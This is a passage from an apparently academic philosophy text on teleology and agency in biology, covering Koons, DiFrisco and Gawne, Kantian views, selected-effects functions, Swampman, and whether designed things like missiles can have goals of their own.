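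The dispute is also partly about the word "cause". Desmond and Huneman think that when Walsh denies that teleological explanations are causal, he means that they do not describe how one thing produces another, as a blow produces a dent. They warn that if we broaden the word far enough, any statement about what depends on what will count as causal, and it will matter less whether explanations by goals are causal. Woodward's test is not that broad. It excludes the dependence of many proofs on the fact that seven is prime, because nobody can intervene on that fact.

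Desmond and Huneman also point out that whether a goal counts as a cause can depend on how finely we describe it. For example, if the mouse had wanted a nut lying next to the cheese, it would still have gone east. So wanting the cheese rather than the nut made no difference to where it went, although wanting food rather than its nest did. The same is true of ordinary causes. A red light causes a driver to stop, even though it makes no difference whether the light is scarlet or crimson.

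### Koons's higher-order causes

In the rearranged maze, the connection between a passage and the cheese is one of the causes of the mouse's choice. Koons builds a definition of teleology on a similar idea. He begins with Wright's formula for when B occurs for the sake of G. If "→" means "tends to bring about", we can write its two clauses like this:

1. B → G
2. (B → G) → B

Koons calls this higher-order causation, because in the second clause a causal connection is itself a cause. If he is right, a teleological explanation is a causal explanation with an unusual structure.

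Thompson, in *Teleological, Causal and Evolutionary Explanation*, applies the same formula to the antibodies in his blood. They tend to protect him from flu, and they are there because they tend to protect him. Antibodies already had this tendency before his body made any, so the explanation does not refer to a future event. The formula leaves open how the tendency could lead to the antibodies being there. A person might know about the tendency and get a vaccination, or natural selection might have favoured animals whose bodies go on making antibodies after an infection.

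Ruth Millikan, who developed a theory of function based on natural selection, objected that a fact about what B does now cannot explain why B is there now. She would replace the second clause with the claim that B occurs because past instances of B tended to bring about G. Koons answers that "B tends to bring about G" is a general and timeless fact about how the world works, not a fact about the present case. He argues that such facts can be part of causal explanations of particular conditions.

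We cannot easily test whether a timeless fact is a cause, since nobody can suspend it to see what happens. The mouse is an easier case, because we can change where a passage leads. The squirrel case seems to support Millikan. If a flood is about to rot every acorn in the ground and the squirrel has no way of knowing, it will still bury its acorn, although doing so will not lead to a winter meal this time. The success of burying for earlier squirrels seems to explain the digging. Koons could say that burying still tends to lead to meals in general, but it is not clear how this tendency could affect the squirrel except through what happened to its ancestors.

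The formula is also too broad, as Koons recognises. Ice in the crevice of a rock can hold the crevice open, which allows the ice to stay there. A fast current can keep a channel free of silt, which keeps the current fast. Both cases meet the two clauses, but neither the ice nor the current has a purpose. Koons therefore adds further conditions. On his revised definition, a feature of a kind of thing has a certain effect as its proper function if and only if:

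1. Things of that kind have the feature partly because, in them, it causes that effect.
2. The effects that meet the first condition mostly support one another, and this one contributes to their doing so.
3. Things of that kind exist partly because of this mutual support.

Koons explains mutual support in terms of probability. Roughly, a function fits with the others if carrying it out makes many of them more likely to succeed and does not significantly reduce the chances of most of them. The heart's pumping meets this definition because it helps the lungs, liver and brain work better. The ice does not meet it because the ice has no other functions for the proposed one to support. Koons has to adjust the definition for emergency functions, such as slowing the metabolism after a massive injury, which the body carries out only when many other functions have failed.

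These conditions involve only causes and probabilities, which supports the view that we can define having a function in causal terms. But they apply to features that a kind of thing regularly has, so we cannot use them to explain what Joan's trip to the kitchen was for. They also link a function to the existence of the things that have it, and the same link created a problem for the autonomy theorists in the case of a person waving at a waiter.

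### End states without goals

An explanation can also cite an end state without citing a goal or the actual causes. Fisher's explanation of the sex ratio seems to do this, if Sober is right that it works by showing where almost any population would end up. Suppose a generation contains 50 males and 100 females, who together have 300 offspring. The males average six offspring each and the females three, so while this imbalance lasts, a mother of sons can expect twice as many grandchildren as a mother of the same number of daughters.

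The sex ratio case is a problem for anyone who thinks that goals explain in a special, non-causal way, because the population is not aiming at equal numbers of males and females. In some parasitic wasps, for example, brothers compete to mate with their own sisters, and mothers produce mostly daughters. Different mating conditions lead to a different end state, and the wasps do nothing to restore equal numbers.

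Physicists use many such explanations. Desmond and Huneman call them extremal, because they show that some quantity takes its highest or lowest value. For example, a ball in a bowl settles where its potential energy is lowest. That energy is *mgh*, where *m* is the ball's mass, *g* is the strength of gravity and *h* is the ball's height. So the ball comes to rest at the bottom, whichever side we release it from.

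The principle of least action looks even more like an explanation by a goal. Suppose that a ball travels from one place to another in a fixed time. For each path it might take, physicists can calculate a quantity called the action:

*S* = ∫ (*T* − *V*) d*t*

Here *T* is the ball's kinetic energy, *V* is its potential energy, and the integral adds up the difference between them over the whole journey. The actual path is usually the one with the lowest action. The calculation uses where the ball ends up, and Leibniz thought physicists could restate every mechanical explanation in terms of final causes in this way. But Newton's laws give the same path one moment at a time, so we have no reason to think the ball is aiming at anything.

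Desmond and Huneman exclude the ball by requiring that an agent help cause its own purpose to be realised. They admit that philosophers disagree about what this requires. Some researchers have even argued that self-propelled oil droplets are agents.

If determinism is true, the past and the laws of nature allow only one future. A mouse that walked down the bowl to some cheese would then do so every time if we could put the mouse, the cheese and everything else back exactly as they were. In this sense the mouse had no more alternatives than the ball, although it is more natural to say that the mouse could have climbed out, whereas the ball had to roll down. Even if determinism were false, and chance events in the ball's atoms sometimes made it roll the other way, the ball still would not be an agent.

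We might mean instead that the mouse would have done something else if it had wanted something else. This can be true in a deterministic world. Thompson accepts that causal laws can explain everything, yet he also holds that people's goals explain what they do. In his view, an explanation has to address what puzzles the person asking, and a complete list of causes often would not. But the ball, like the mouse, would have done something else under different conditions. If it had been made of iron and there had been a strong magnet on the rim, it might have stayed at the top.

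The difference between them must therefore lie in which conditions matter. The ball's next movement depends on its speed and the slope beneath it, but not on where the slope leads. If we dig a deep pit further down, the ball sets off exactly as before, but a mouse that knows about the pit takes another way down. Whether or not determinism is true, the mouse's next movement depends on what that movement would lead to, as far as the mouse can tell.

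So we can distinguish goals from equilibria in a deterministic world. But we did this by describing what the mouse's behaviour causally depends on, so the distinction does not help to show that explanations by goals are non-causal. It may also exclude bacteria from having goals. *E. coli* swims towards the chemical alpha-methylaspartate, which it cannot use as food. The cell responds to whether the concentration is rising, much as the ball responds to the slope, and not to whether there is food at the end. Plastic cheese might fool a mouse too, but the mouse would probably learn to ignore it.

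### Are goals redundant?

Even if goals differ from equilibria, biologists may have no use for them. James DiFrisco and Richard Gawne argue this in *Biological agency* (2025), a critique in the *Journal of Evolutionary Biology*. They criticise the idea that all organisms, even those without nervous systems, have a capacity for goal-directed activity that neither mechanisms nor natural selection can explain. They recognise only two kinds of goal-directedness. Biological goal-directedness is adaptation, which natural selection explains. Cognitive goal-directedness requires a complex nervous system, and perhaps very few species have it. They find no further kind that yeast, ferns and mammals share.

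Biologists explain how a wound heals by describing the signalling molecules that control clotting, inflammation and the growth of new cells. Natural selection explains why these processes help animals to survive. If we add that the body's goal is to heal, we do not learn which molecules to look for or why healing sometimes fails. Similarly, *E. coli* can switch to digesting lactose when lactose is present and glucose is scarce. Two proteins that respond to the sugars control the genes involved. DiFrisco and Gawne think the biochemistry and the history of selection already explain this switch, even if we call it a decision.

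Maturana and Varela also thought that a complete causal account makes goals unnecessary, but DiFrisco and Gawne add the problem that the same behaviour can be evidence for many different goals. If a stem cell dies instead of developing into a specialised cell, it may have failed to reach its goal, or dying may have been its goal. Researchers can ask a person what their goal was, but they can't ask a cell. Animals also tend towards death from many starting points and despite disturbances, yet no biologist treats death as their goal.

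They think natural selection can settle questions that behaviour leaves open. Males of *Antechinus*, a genus of small marsupials, mate so frantically in the breeding season that they become ill and die soon afterwards. To find out whether this is adaptive, we have to check whether these males have more offspring than males that hold back. Some insects lay their eggs on car bonnets, apparently mistaking them for water. This harms their offspring, but past selection can explain it, because the cues the insects follow led their ancestors to water.

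Quanta Magazine (2026) reports DiFrisco's related worry that agency is a psychological concept, and that applying it to all of biology risks crediting every living thing with a hidden kind of self-awareness. People do see goals too readily. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short film of two triangles and a circle moving around, and most viewers described the shapes as having intentions.

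The science writer Philip Ball, in *A response to 'Biological agency'*, agrees that anyone who claimed that neither mechanisms nor natural selection can explain agency would need strong evidence. But he thinks DiFrisco and Gawne have chosen too broad a target. Walsh and Fulda, for instance, allow that every event has a cause, so a complete mechanism for the lactose switch would not refute them. But they must show what we would lose by leaving goals out. Fulda accepts this, and says an account of agency must both locate agency among causes and show that it is indispensable for explanation.

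Desmond and Huneman suggest a case in which an explanation might need goals. Suppose that an organism's ancestors evolved a certain behaviour in one environment, and the environment then changes radically. The organism responds by doing something new that suits the new conditions. Selection in the old environment does not seem to explain why the new behaviour works, except as a lucky coincidence. We could explain it better by saying that the organism has a goal and has found another way to reach it.

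A defender of natural selection can reply that flexibility itself evolved. If an organism's ancestors lived in changeable surroundings, selection could have favoured those that adjusted to certain cues, and the apparently new environment may contain the same cues. Desmond and Huneman accept that this might be right, but say it depends on when two environments count as the same for the purposes of selection, which is a difficult question. They conclude only that nobody has yet shown that biologists can do without agency.

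DiFrisco and Gawne seem to be right that biologists learn little about healing or the lactose switch by citing goals. But an explanation can be worth having even if it does not lead to new experiments. Someone who asks why the mouse went west may want to know what it was after. A description of the mouse's neurons would tell them this only if they could work out from the description that the mouse wanted its nest.

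The problem about evidence is also less serious for the mouse than for the stem cell. A single run is consistent with many goals, but we can rule out most of them by moving the cheese and blocking passages. It is harder to say whether *E. coli* is after food or only after certain molecules. If it is after food, that is probably because of what swimming towards those molecules did for its ancestors, so in this case natural selection does seem to determine the goal.

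### Indispensable, but not a feature of the world

Biology might need explanations that appeal to goals even if nothing in nature has goals. Desmond and Huneman defend this position on Kantian grounds. They treat whether we can replace such explanations without loss and whether the explanations refer to something in the world as separate questions.

| | Goals are features of the world | Goals are not features of the world |
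|---|---|---|
| **We cannot do without them** | Neo-Aristotelian option: Walsh, Moreno and Mossio | Kantian option |
| **We can do without them** | Possible, but Desmond and Huneman find it unconvincing | Neo-Fisherian option: goals are shorthand, mainly for natural selection |

DiFrisco and Gawne are closest to the Neo-Fisherian option, though they think even the shorthand misleads people unless biologists say clearly that it is a metaphor.

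Kant imagined finding a regular hexagon in the sand. The laws of nature allow wind and water to leave many shapes, and make a regular hexagon no more likely than the others. We can make sense of it only by supposing that the idea of a hexagon guided whoever drew it. Kant thought we understand organisms in a similar way. The parts of an eye have to fit together very precisely for the eye to see, and the laws of nature make this arrangement no more likely than countless others. The arrangement no longer looks like an accident once we think of the parts as being for sight.

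Kant held that the idea of a purpose guides our inquiries into living things without being an objective feature of them. He therefore did not conclude that anything in nature aims at sight. A biologist who asks how a bird's hollow bones help it fly may discover a great deal, but only about mechanisms.

This does not make goals a convenient fiction. For Desmond and Huneman, we need the idea of a purpose because our kind of reason cannot get from general laws to a particular organism without thinking of the organism as a purposive whole. They deny that the need comes from evolved biases or limited computing power. DiFrisco and Gawne, by contrast, suggest that people ascribe goals to simple organisms because of a bias that careful reasoning can correct.

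Darwin weakened this argument. Kant thought that mechanical laws alone could have produced something like an eye only by chance, but natural selection makes such things much more likely without anything aiming at them. Desmond and Huneman reply that nobody has shown that selection can explain all purposive behaviour. That is a reason to keep explaining behaviour by goals for now, but it does not show that reasoners like us could never do without such explanations.

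*With Kant, Beyond Kant* draws on Nahas and Sachs's distinction between justifying teleological explanation in biology and arguing that organisms really are purposive. The Kantian option does only the first, which changes what the conditions for a teleological explanation could be. A Kantian can describe, in causal terms, the kind of organisation that leads us to judge that a squirrel has goals, but on this view the organisation does not make that judgement true.

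## Must an agent have the right history?

Natural selection might determine an organism's goals. It seems to explain, for example, why *E. coli* is after food rather than just certain molecules. But if organisms get their goals from their history, a thing without the right history might have no goals, even if it behaved exactly like an agent. The main support for this idea comes from a theory about the parts of organisms.

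### Functions as selected effects

A squirrel's heart pumps blood and makes a thumping sound, but only the pumping is its function. The selected-effects theory, which Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander developed in the 1980s, explains the difference by what hearts did in the past. Animals whose hearts pumped well left more offspring than those whose hearts pumped badly, and the offspring inherited the better hearts. The sound did not affect how many offspring they had. In *Functions as Selected Effects*, first published in 1991, Neander (2022) defines a trait's proper function as the effect for which natural selection selected it.

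Functions are harder to separate from accidents in a theory that ignores the past. Robert Cummins, for example, identified a part's functions with the causal roles it plays in a complex system. *Rethinking Biological Functions* explains that, on this view, a heart's pressure waves count as a function, just as its contractions do. On the selected-effects theory, the pressure waves are a by-product, because they are not what made hearts useful to our ancestors.

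A defective heart can also have a function because of its past. Suppose a squirrel is born with a heart valve so leaky that the heart moves hardly any blood. On the selected-effects theory, the heart still has the function of pumping, because it comes from a long line of hearts that natural selection favoured for pumping. If a heart's function were whatever it can do now, pumping would not be this heart's function, so the heart could not be failing at it.

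Paul Sheldon Davies objected that the theory cannot allow for defective hearts after all. If a heart belongs to the favoured kind only when it can do what the successful hearts did, then a heart that cannot pump does not belong to the kind and has no function that it could fail to perform. The natural reply is that a heart belongs to the kind because of the inherited genes and the development that produced it, regardless of what it can do. This reply makes the theory even more historical, because the heart's present abilities no longer help determine whether it is a heart.

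Two hearts with the same structure would beat in the same way even if only one had ancestors, so the history that gives a heart its function does not help it to beat. Neander (2017), in *Functional analysis and the species design*, accepts that selected functions do not have this kind of causal effect, but argues that they still matter when physiologists explain how bodies work. They could matter, for example, because physiologists usually describe a heart that works properly, and we have to know what hearts are for to know which ones work properly.

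Christopher Boorse doubted that physiologists have evolution in mind when they talk about functions. According to Nahas, Boorse pointed out that such talk had meaning before anyone had a theory of evolution. Millikan can reply that she is proposing a theoretical definition, much as chemists did when they identified water with H₂O, rather than analysing what people mean by "function". Neander, by contrast, thinks conceptual analysis has an important place here, but she analyses the concept modern biologists use. On either approach, the fact that the theory would have surprised an earlier physiologist is not a decisive objection.

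### From hearts to agents

So far this is a theory of what traits are for. It leaves open what it takes to be an agent. To turn it into a condition on agency, one has to add a premise about how goals are related to functions:

1. A system has a goal only if something in it has the function of bringing that goal about.
2. Something has a function only if natural selection favoured earlier things of its kind for one of their effects.
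3. So a system has goals only if something in it has a history of selection.

The second premise is the selected-effects theory, which someone could accept without accepting the first. Larry Wright, whose work helped inspire the theory, warned against treating function as "all there is to teleology" (quoted in Nahas). If a mouse finds a new route to some cheese whenever we block the old one, this seems to show that it is after the cheese, even if we don't know what any part of its brain is for.

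A defender of the first premise could say that not everything that steers an animal is a goal. A tumour might make a mouse turn left repeatedly, and we need some way to distinguish the tumour from a desire for cheese. A function would do this, since the tumour does not have the function of making the mouse turn left. But we can also distinguish them by moving the cheese, since the mouse will adjust its path if the desire is steering it but not if the tumour is. So the premise needs more support than this.

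### Swampman

The best-known test of whether an agent's past matters comes from Donald Davidson. In 1987 he imagined standing in a swamp when lightning strikes a dead tree nearby. His body breaks down into its elements, and by coincidence the tree turns into an exact physical duplicate of him, made of different molecules. The duplicate, Swampman, walks out of the swamp and moves into Davidson's house. He seems to recognise Davidson's friends and to write philosophy articles, and nobody can tell him from Davidson.

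Davidson still thought there was a difference. Swampman cannot recognise Davidson's friends, because he has never met them. He does not mean anything by the word "house", because he did not learn it in a way that would connect it with houses. Davidson did not see how Swampman could have any thoughts. But he added in a footnote that he was not denying that an accidental or artificial object could think. Swampman just needs time to acquire the right causal connections with the things around him.

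Millikan had told a similar story in 1984, in which randomly moving molecules come together to form your exact double. She wrote that the double would have no beliefs, intentions or hopes, because its evolutionary history would be wrong. In *On Swampkinds*, a paper from the 1990s, Millikan (2014) observes that Davidson was interested in what a person has learned from dealing with the world, while she was interested in natural selection. She thinks that a thought can be about a particular thing only if the thinker has both kinds of history.

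Something can have one history without the other. A human brain that grew up in a vat would have the usual evolutionary past but would never have dealt with houses or people. After a year in Davidson's house, Swampman would have dealt with both but would still have no ancestors. Davidson would presumably grant him thoughts by then. Millikan's reasons suggest that she would not, since using a brain for a year does not make it a product of natural selection.

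Millikan accepts the odd consequence that none of Swampman's organs works properly or improperly, except relative to what some observer wants. On her view, if his brain would make good soup for a cannibal, making soup is as much its function as thinking. Nothing determines whether he is using his brain correctly, so she concludes that he thinks neither truly nor falsely, and therefore does not think.

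### Is it only a dispute about words?

Millikan also considers the worry that the question is only about how to use the word "thinking". She recalls William James's story about campers who argued over whether one could go round a squirrel clinging to a tree. As they circled the trunk, the squirrel moved too, always keeping its belly towards them. They went round it in the sense of being north, east, south and west of it in turn, but not in the sense of being in front of it, beside it and then behind it. People who do one of these normally do the other, so our past use of the words does not decide the case. Perhaps "thinking" is similar, since ordinary thinkers have both a certain kind of brain and a certain kind of past.

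Millikan answers that the two cases differ in what we can learn from them. A student can learn about frogs in general by dissecting one, because frogs inherit copies of one another's genes and natural selection keeps removing harmful variants. We could also learn about Davidson by examining Swampman, because they have the same inner structure. Millikan argues that neither reason connects Swampman with the rest of us. Humans generally have a salivation reflex, so Davidson probably has one, and so Swampman probably has one too. She agrees that this inference is sound, but she thinks it gives us no empirical connection between Swampman and humans in general. In her view, human psychology studies a historical species to which Swampman does not belong.

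This is a good argument that Swampman is not human. Neander draws the same conclusion because biologists define species by descent. A chance duplicate of a squirrel would not be a squirrel either. But an agent does not have to belong to any particular species. If a certain organisation makes something an agent, then a duplicate with that organisation is an agent, just as gold that formed by accident would be gold.

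Millikan expects some readers to appeal to a definition of this sort. She replies that nothing empirical follows from a definition in terms of functional roles unless we also know which material carries them out. That seems too strong. We can predict that anything that keeps itself going only by using energy from its food will eventually die if we starve it, whatever its history. She might say that the prediction follows from the definition together with physics, but it would still be a useful thing to know about Swampman.

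### Replies to the thought experiment

Some people reject the Swampman case itself. According to Millikan, biologists laugh at it because large molecules such as haemoglobin cannot form when amino acids collide by chance, even at the right angles and energies. Cells build them through long sequences of reactions, with the right catalysts at each stage. She suggests, as a joke, that physics would allow Swampman to form if the decay of Davidson's corpse ran in reverse. But then Swampman would run backwards too. His cells would get younger, and he would remember the movements he was about to make.

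*Why 'Swampman' would not even get as far as thinking it was* makes a different objection, that the thought experiment fails because it ignores some of its own details. Swampman comes into existence suddenly, and in a different place from Davidson. The difference in place matters a little, because he would see the swamp from another angle and so would not do exactly what Davidson would have done. But the question about history requires only that Swampman acts as anyone with that body would in that place, not that he and Davidson keep acting alike.

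Swampman's improbability does little to defend the view that goals depend on history. That view implies that a duplicate without the history would have no goals, whether or not one ever appears. But an unlikely case is a weaker objection to a theoretical definition than to an account of what people ordinarily mean, because a theoretical definition is meant to organise what we find in nature.

Another reply is that Davidson was wrong. Hilary Putnam had called it absurd to think that people in relevantly similar physical states could differ psychologically. Many people have the same intuition about Swampman, but this only sets one intuition against another.

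Davidson denied that Swampman can remember or recognise things, and both imply a past. Swampman cannot remember Davidson's house for the same reason that nobody can remember a party they did not attend. This does not show that he cannot want a drink. Suppose he is badly dehydrated, goes to a tap, finds that it does not work and tries another. "In order to drink" seems a good explanation of what he does. Davidson would object that Swampman has no concept of water, but bacteria have no concepts either. Davidson's verdict, even if it is right, is about thought, and the question here is whether a thing can have goals without thinking.

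### The chance squirrel

A squirrel makes a better test, because fewer people would insist that it has beliefs. Suppose lightning strikes a tree stump and the molecules happen to form a duplicate of a young squirrel in its first autumn. The new squirrel picks up an acorn, carries it a few metres and buries it. This squirrel has no ancestors and has never learned anything, and nobody designed it.

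The table shows what the selected-effects theory, the autonomy theory and the ecological account imply about this squirrel. All the verdicts are inferences, since none of these accounts was devised with such a case in mind.

| | Does its heart have a function? | Is it an agent when it appears? | Would time change the verdict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Selected-effects theory** | No | No, if goals require selected functions; otherwise the theory leaves this open | Possibly, through learning |
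| **Autonomy theory** | Yes, because the heart helps to maintain the other organs | Yes, or very soon afterwards | Perhaps, within minutes |
| **Ecological account** | Yes, if its beating serves the squirrel's goals | Yes, if it pursues goals persistently and plastically | No |

*Rethinking Biological Functions* notes that some versions of the selected-effects theory allow forms of selection other than evolution, so the squirrel's traits could acquire functions over time. The squirrel might learn by trial and error, keeping habits that get it food and dropping those that do not. If such learning counts as selection, the surviving habits would have functions, though its heart still would not. If the squirrel bred, selection could also begin to act on its descendants. We might then have to say that a distant descendant is an agent and the first squirrel was not, even if they behaved exactly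 alike.

The autonomy theory might require a short delay before the squirrel's heart has a function. On this theory, an organ's function helps to explain why the organ still exists, but when the squirrel first appears, its heart exists only because of the lightning. A few minutes later, the heart still exists partly because it has been pumping. So even a theory about present organisation may need a little history, though only of the squirrel's own activity. An autonomy theorist could avoid the delay by requiring only that the parts depend on one another now.

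The ecological account has no such problem, because it refers to what a system tends to do. Nahas adds that an agent's many goals have to fit together into a way of life, and that this way of life stems from dispositions that make it the kind of agent it is. The chance squirrel didn't live the first part of a squirrel's life, but it would have the same dispositions as the squirrel it duplicates.

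An individual organism's development is also a history, longer than a few minutes but shorter than millions of years. Rama (2022), in *Agential Teleosemantics*, argues that evolutionary explanations, as biologists understood them for most of the twentieth century, lack the causal basis needed to account for teleology. He looks instead to the organism's development, which he thinks an agent-like system regulates according to how well the results suit the organism. The chance squirrel never developed from an embryo, although it could still grow and heal. So anyone who thinks an agent must have the right history has to specify which history.

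### The argument from history

We can now state the argument that the chance squirrel is not an agent. Let *H* be whichever history is supposed to matter.

1. Only things with history *H* meet the conditions for being an agent.
2. This thing lacks *H*.
3. So this thing is not an agent.

The argument is valid, and in the case of the chance squirrel the second premise is true by stipulation.

The view that an agent must have the right history is compatible with the distinction between conditions and content. The argument for it is about conditions, and a history is a causal condition like any other. A history could therefore be required even if the content of a teleological explanation cannot be put in causal terms. Someone could agree with Walsh that goals explain without being causes, and still hold that only evolved things have goals.

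A condition can legitimately refer to the past. For example, a forged banknote is not legal money, even if no test on the paper and ink could tell it from a real one. Whether something is an agent could also depend on its history.

The distinction does show that the first premise needs its own defence. The content of "in order to eat it in winter" includes nothing about ancestors, so we cannot establish the premise by spelling out that content alone. We also cannot infer it from the fact that every uncontroversial agent has evolved, because every uncontroversial agent also contains carbon, and it does not follow that an agent must contain carbon.

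Natural selection produces organisms that can pursue goals, but this does not justify the word "only" in the premise. If selection matters because it produces a certain organisation, then anything with that organisation can pursue goals, including the chance squirrel. The premise holds only if history contributes something that the squirrel's present organisation cannot.

### Do standards of success need a past?

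The most promising candidate is the standard by which behaviour succeeds or fails. In *Normativity without Artifice*, Bauer (2007) explains why such standards are hard to find in present facts. A male alligator's water dance is for courtship even if no female responds. The launching apparatus for Samuel Langley's early aircraft was supposed to provide the initial lift, but the laws of physics made that impossible. What a thing is supposed to do can therefore differ from what it does, what it tends to do and even what it could do.

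A defender of the argument from history can add that examining only what the chance squirrel is like now tells us what it does, tends to do and could do, but not what it is supposed to do. A history of selection provides this fact because it picks out the effect for which natural selection favoured earlier things of the same kind. On this view, without such a history, nothing the squirrel does could be a success or a failure, and explaining its behaviour by a goal would be a mistake.

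The appeal to history works best for parts that have never worked. Take a squirrel born blind. Its eyes have never helped keep it alive, so it is hard for an autonomy theorist to say that they are for seeing. The theorist could compare them with other squirrels' eyes, but that goes beyond the organisation of this squirrel. A selected-effects theorist can say that they are for seeing because its ancestors' eyes helped them to see.

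#### Does selection provide standards?

It is less clear that selection can provide a standard at all. Bauer points out that some organisms act in ways that keep their lineages going and others do not, but it does not obviously follow that the surviving lineages have met a standard rather than just not died out. He quotes William James, who thought that biologists talk "as if the mere body that owns the brain had interests". In James's view, an onlooker or the animal itself may care about survival, but the organs have no interest in it.

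Bauer also argues that a standard that comes only from past selection would make no difference to whether a lineage dies out. By contrast, when people follow a rule, it affects their behaviour, because they notice mistakes and correct them. Bauer believes that there are real standards in nature, but he classes "merely historical correction" as an imitation of one.

Luca Corti's objection to the autonomy theory applies here too. If we cannot derive what an organism ought to do from what it needs in order to exist, we cannot derive it from what helped its ancestors to reproduce either, since facts about the past are no better a basis for the derivation than facts about the present.

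A selected-effects theorist could reply that the standard is conditional. A heart pumps badly relative to the effect for which selection favoured hearts, and we need not add that hearts ought to pump in any deeper sense. This is reasonable, but the chance squirrel can have conditional standards too, such as whether a hiding place suits the goal of eating the acorn later. So a history may help to determine a conditional standard, but it is not the only thing that can.

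#### Standards from goals

A rival theory derives the standards for an organism's parts from the organism's goals. *Rethinking Functions* (2024) describes it as the view that a trait's functions are its regular contributions to goals such as survival, reproduction, development and helping others. The paper replies to Hundertmark and colleagues, who had argued that we cannot understand functions without selection.

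The usual objection to this theory is that it counts lucky accidents as functions. Boorse accepted that a Bible in a soldier's pocket is functioning as a shield if it happens to stop a bullet. Nahas thinks we can avoid this without looking to the object's origin. If one soldier's helmet stops a bullet and another's Bible does, both objects help to keep their owners alive, and both soldiers are lucky that the bullet did not land a few centimetres away. But the goal of staying alive explains why the first soldier is wearing a helmet, not why the second is carrying a Bible, so only the helmet has the function of stopping bullets. A scrap of metal that a soldier picked up and used as a shield would have this function too, although nobody made it for that.

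The standard then comes from the goal, not from a history of selection. The soldier wears the helmet for protection, so it is a good helmet if it stops bullets and has failed if it shatters.

Nahas extends this to organisms. The black heron spreads its wings over shallow water, and the shade attracts fish and makes them easier to see. In this activity the wings are for catching fish, even if they are for something else when the heron flies. He also says that an organ can have a function because the organism developed it as a means to some end. This would help explain what the blind squirrel's eyes are for, since they grew through a process directed at producing working eyes. But the explanation would not cover a chance duplicate of the squirrel, whose eyes did not grow at all. We would probably have to say that the duplicate's eyes are not for anything, as the selected-effects theory also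 implies.

The theories disagree more clearly about parts that partly work. Suppose that lightning produces a duplicate of a squirrel with a leaking heart valve. The two squirrels get tired at the same point and would benefit from the same treatment. On the selected-effects theory, only the original has a defective heart. On the other views, both hearts are too weak for what the squirrels are trying to do, or for what their other organs need. A vet who examined both squirrels and knew about the lightning would probably still say that both had something wrong with them. This suggests that we have another standard that does not depend on ancestors, though it does not refute the selected-effects theory as an account of how evolutionary biologists use the word "function".

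A defender of the argument from history can still reply that Nahas assumes the soldier has goals. If goals also depend on selection, deriving standards from them does not help. We therefore need some reason to think that the chance squirrel's present state could determine its goals.

#### Which conditions are normal?

Millikan gives an argument that it could not, although hers is about what thoughts refer to. Suppose Swampman sees Davidson's sister-in-law in the garden and takes her for Davidson's wife. To call this a mistake, we have to know that his thought was about the wife. If we say it was about whoever tends to cause thoughts of that kind under normal conditions, we have to say what is normal for Swampman, because the sister-in-law would also cause them in bad light, and so would any convincing lookalike. We cannot appeal to the conditions in which humans usually live, because he isn't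 human, or to those in which he learned to recognise people, because he never learned to.

The ecological account faces a similar difficulty. It identifies a goal as a state that a system tends to reach in a range of circumstances, and we need to know which circumstances count. The chance squirrel might bury a realistic plastic acorn as readily as a real one. Perhaps its goal is only to bury objects that look like acorns, in which case burying a plastic one is a success.

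We can make progress on this by watching what the squirrel does next. Suppose it digs up the plastic acorn when hungry, bites it, drops it and looks for another. After this happens a few times, it stops burying plastic ones. By changing its behaviour, the squirrel treats the plastic acorn as a failure, and we can tell this without deciding which conditions are normal or asking about its ancestors. This standard makes a difference to what the squirrel does, so it is also the kind that Bauer found missing in selection.

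*E. coli* is a harder case, because a single cell may never correct itself in this way. A chance duplicate of *E. coli* would swim towards alpha-methylaspartate, which it cannot use, and would not learn to stop. An autonomy theorist could say that this is a mistake because only real food helps to maintain the cell. If we reject that answer, there may be no fact about whether the duplicate's goal is food or certain molecules. For ordinary *E. coli*, past selection could determine which of these is the goal.

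The same may be true of some of the chance squirrel's goals. A young squirrel has never seen a winter, and it might bury acorns in October without being sensitive to whether they will still be there in January. If so, an ordinary young squirrel may bury an acorn "in order to eat it in winter" only because burying acorns fed its ancestors, and that explanation would be false of the duplicate. But if the duplicate waits until a jay has gone before it digs, it is at least trying to hide the acorn. An agent without a past can therefore have fewer or vaguer goals for us to cite, but still have some.

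## Can something made by a designer have goals of its own?

The squirrel that lightning assembled from a tree stump had neither ancestors nor a designer. A guided missile has a designer, which seems to be a different reason for denying that it has goals of its own. It chases an aircraft because engineers built it to, so it is natural to say that the goal belongs to them, or to whoever fires the missile.

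We might conclude that nothing with a designer could ever be an agent. Whether this follows depends on what we mean by a thing's origin, because arguments about origin run together at least three questions:

- Construction: how did the thing come to exist?
- Goal-setting: who or what gave it the goals it has?
- Maintenance: what keeps it in existence now?

How a thing is maintained is a fact about its present, but it comes up in arguments about origin because most things people build also need people to maintain them. Being built, trained and maintained by people don't always go together. Nobody built a sheepdog, but breeders chose its ancestors for their tendency to herd, and a shepherd trained it. Its own body digests its food and heals its cuts.

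| | Construction | Goal-setting | Maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Guided missile** | Engineers built it | Its designers and whoever fires it | Technicians |
| **Sheepdog** | Its mother gave birth to it | Partly breeders and a shepherd | Its own body, with food from the shepherd |
| **Squirrel** | Its mother gave birth to it | Perhaps natural selection and its own learning | Its own body |

The sheepdog also shows that a goal can come from someone else and still be one's own. Breeders are a large part of the reason sheepdogs want to herd, yet many sheepdogs try to round up children or ducks without any command.

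Arguments against made agents often start with how a thing came to exist and end with a conclusion about who set its goals. Fulda, for example, divides purposive systems into artificial ones, such as missiles and thermostats, and naturally occurring ones. He says that the goals of artificial systems come from design and are therefore derivative, while naturally occurring systems determine their own goals, which makes them agents. But "artificial" describes a system's origin, not whether its goals are derivative. The division leaves no room for something that people built and that now has goals of its own. There may be no such thing, but sorting systems into these two groups does not show that.

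Fulda's positive account gives some reason to expect that something made by a designer could have goals of its own. Besides comparing agency to viscosity, he compares it to superconductivity, the ability of some materials to carry electricity without resistance. Many materials can do this, and Fulda thinks agency may likewise have many physical bases. Manufacturers produce superconducting wire, and nobody thinks the wire's ability to superconduct is merely derivative. If agency is a pattern of behaviour with many possible physical bases, it is not obvious why a manufactured basis should be excluded.

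### Jonas and Canguilhem on machines

The best-known arguments that machines have only borrowed purposes come from mid-twentieth-century philosophers responding to cybernetics. Nahas discusses several of these arguments.

Hans Jonas asked where the purpose is when a pilot steers a ship. Most people would say it is in the pilot, even if the pilot relies on instruments and motors. If an automatic steering device replaces the pilot, the cyberneticians would have to say the purpose is in the whole arrangement of sensor, motor and the connection between them. Jonas thought this was a mistake, because steering is only a means, and the device has no further end for which it steers.

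He accepted that a human pilot who only follows orders is in a similar position and acts as a robot. To explain the voyage, we have to look to the commander. If the commander is also following orders, we have to look further, until we reach someone with "ultimate concerns" of their own.

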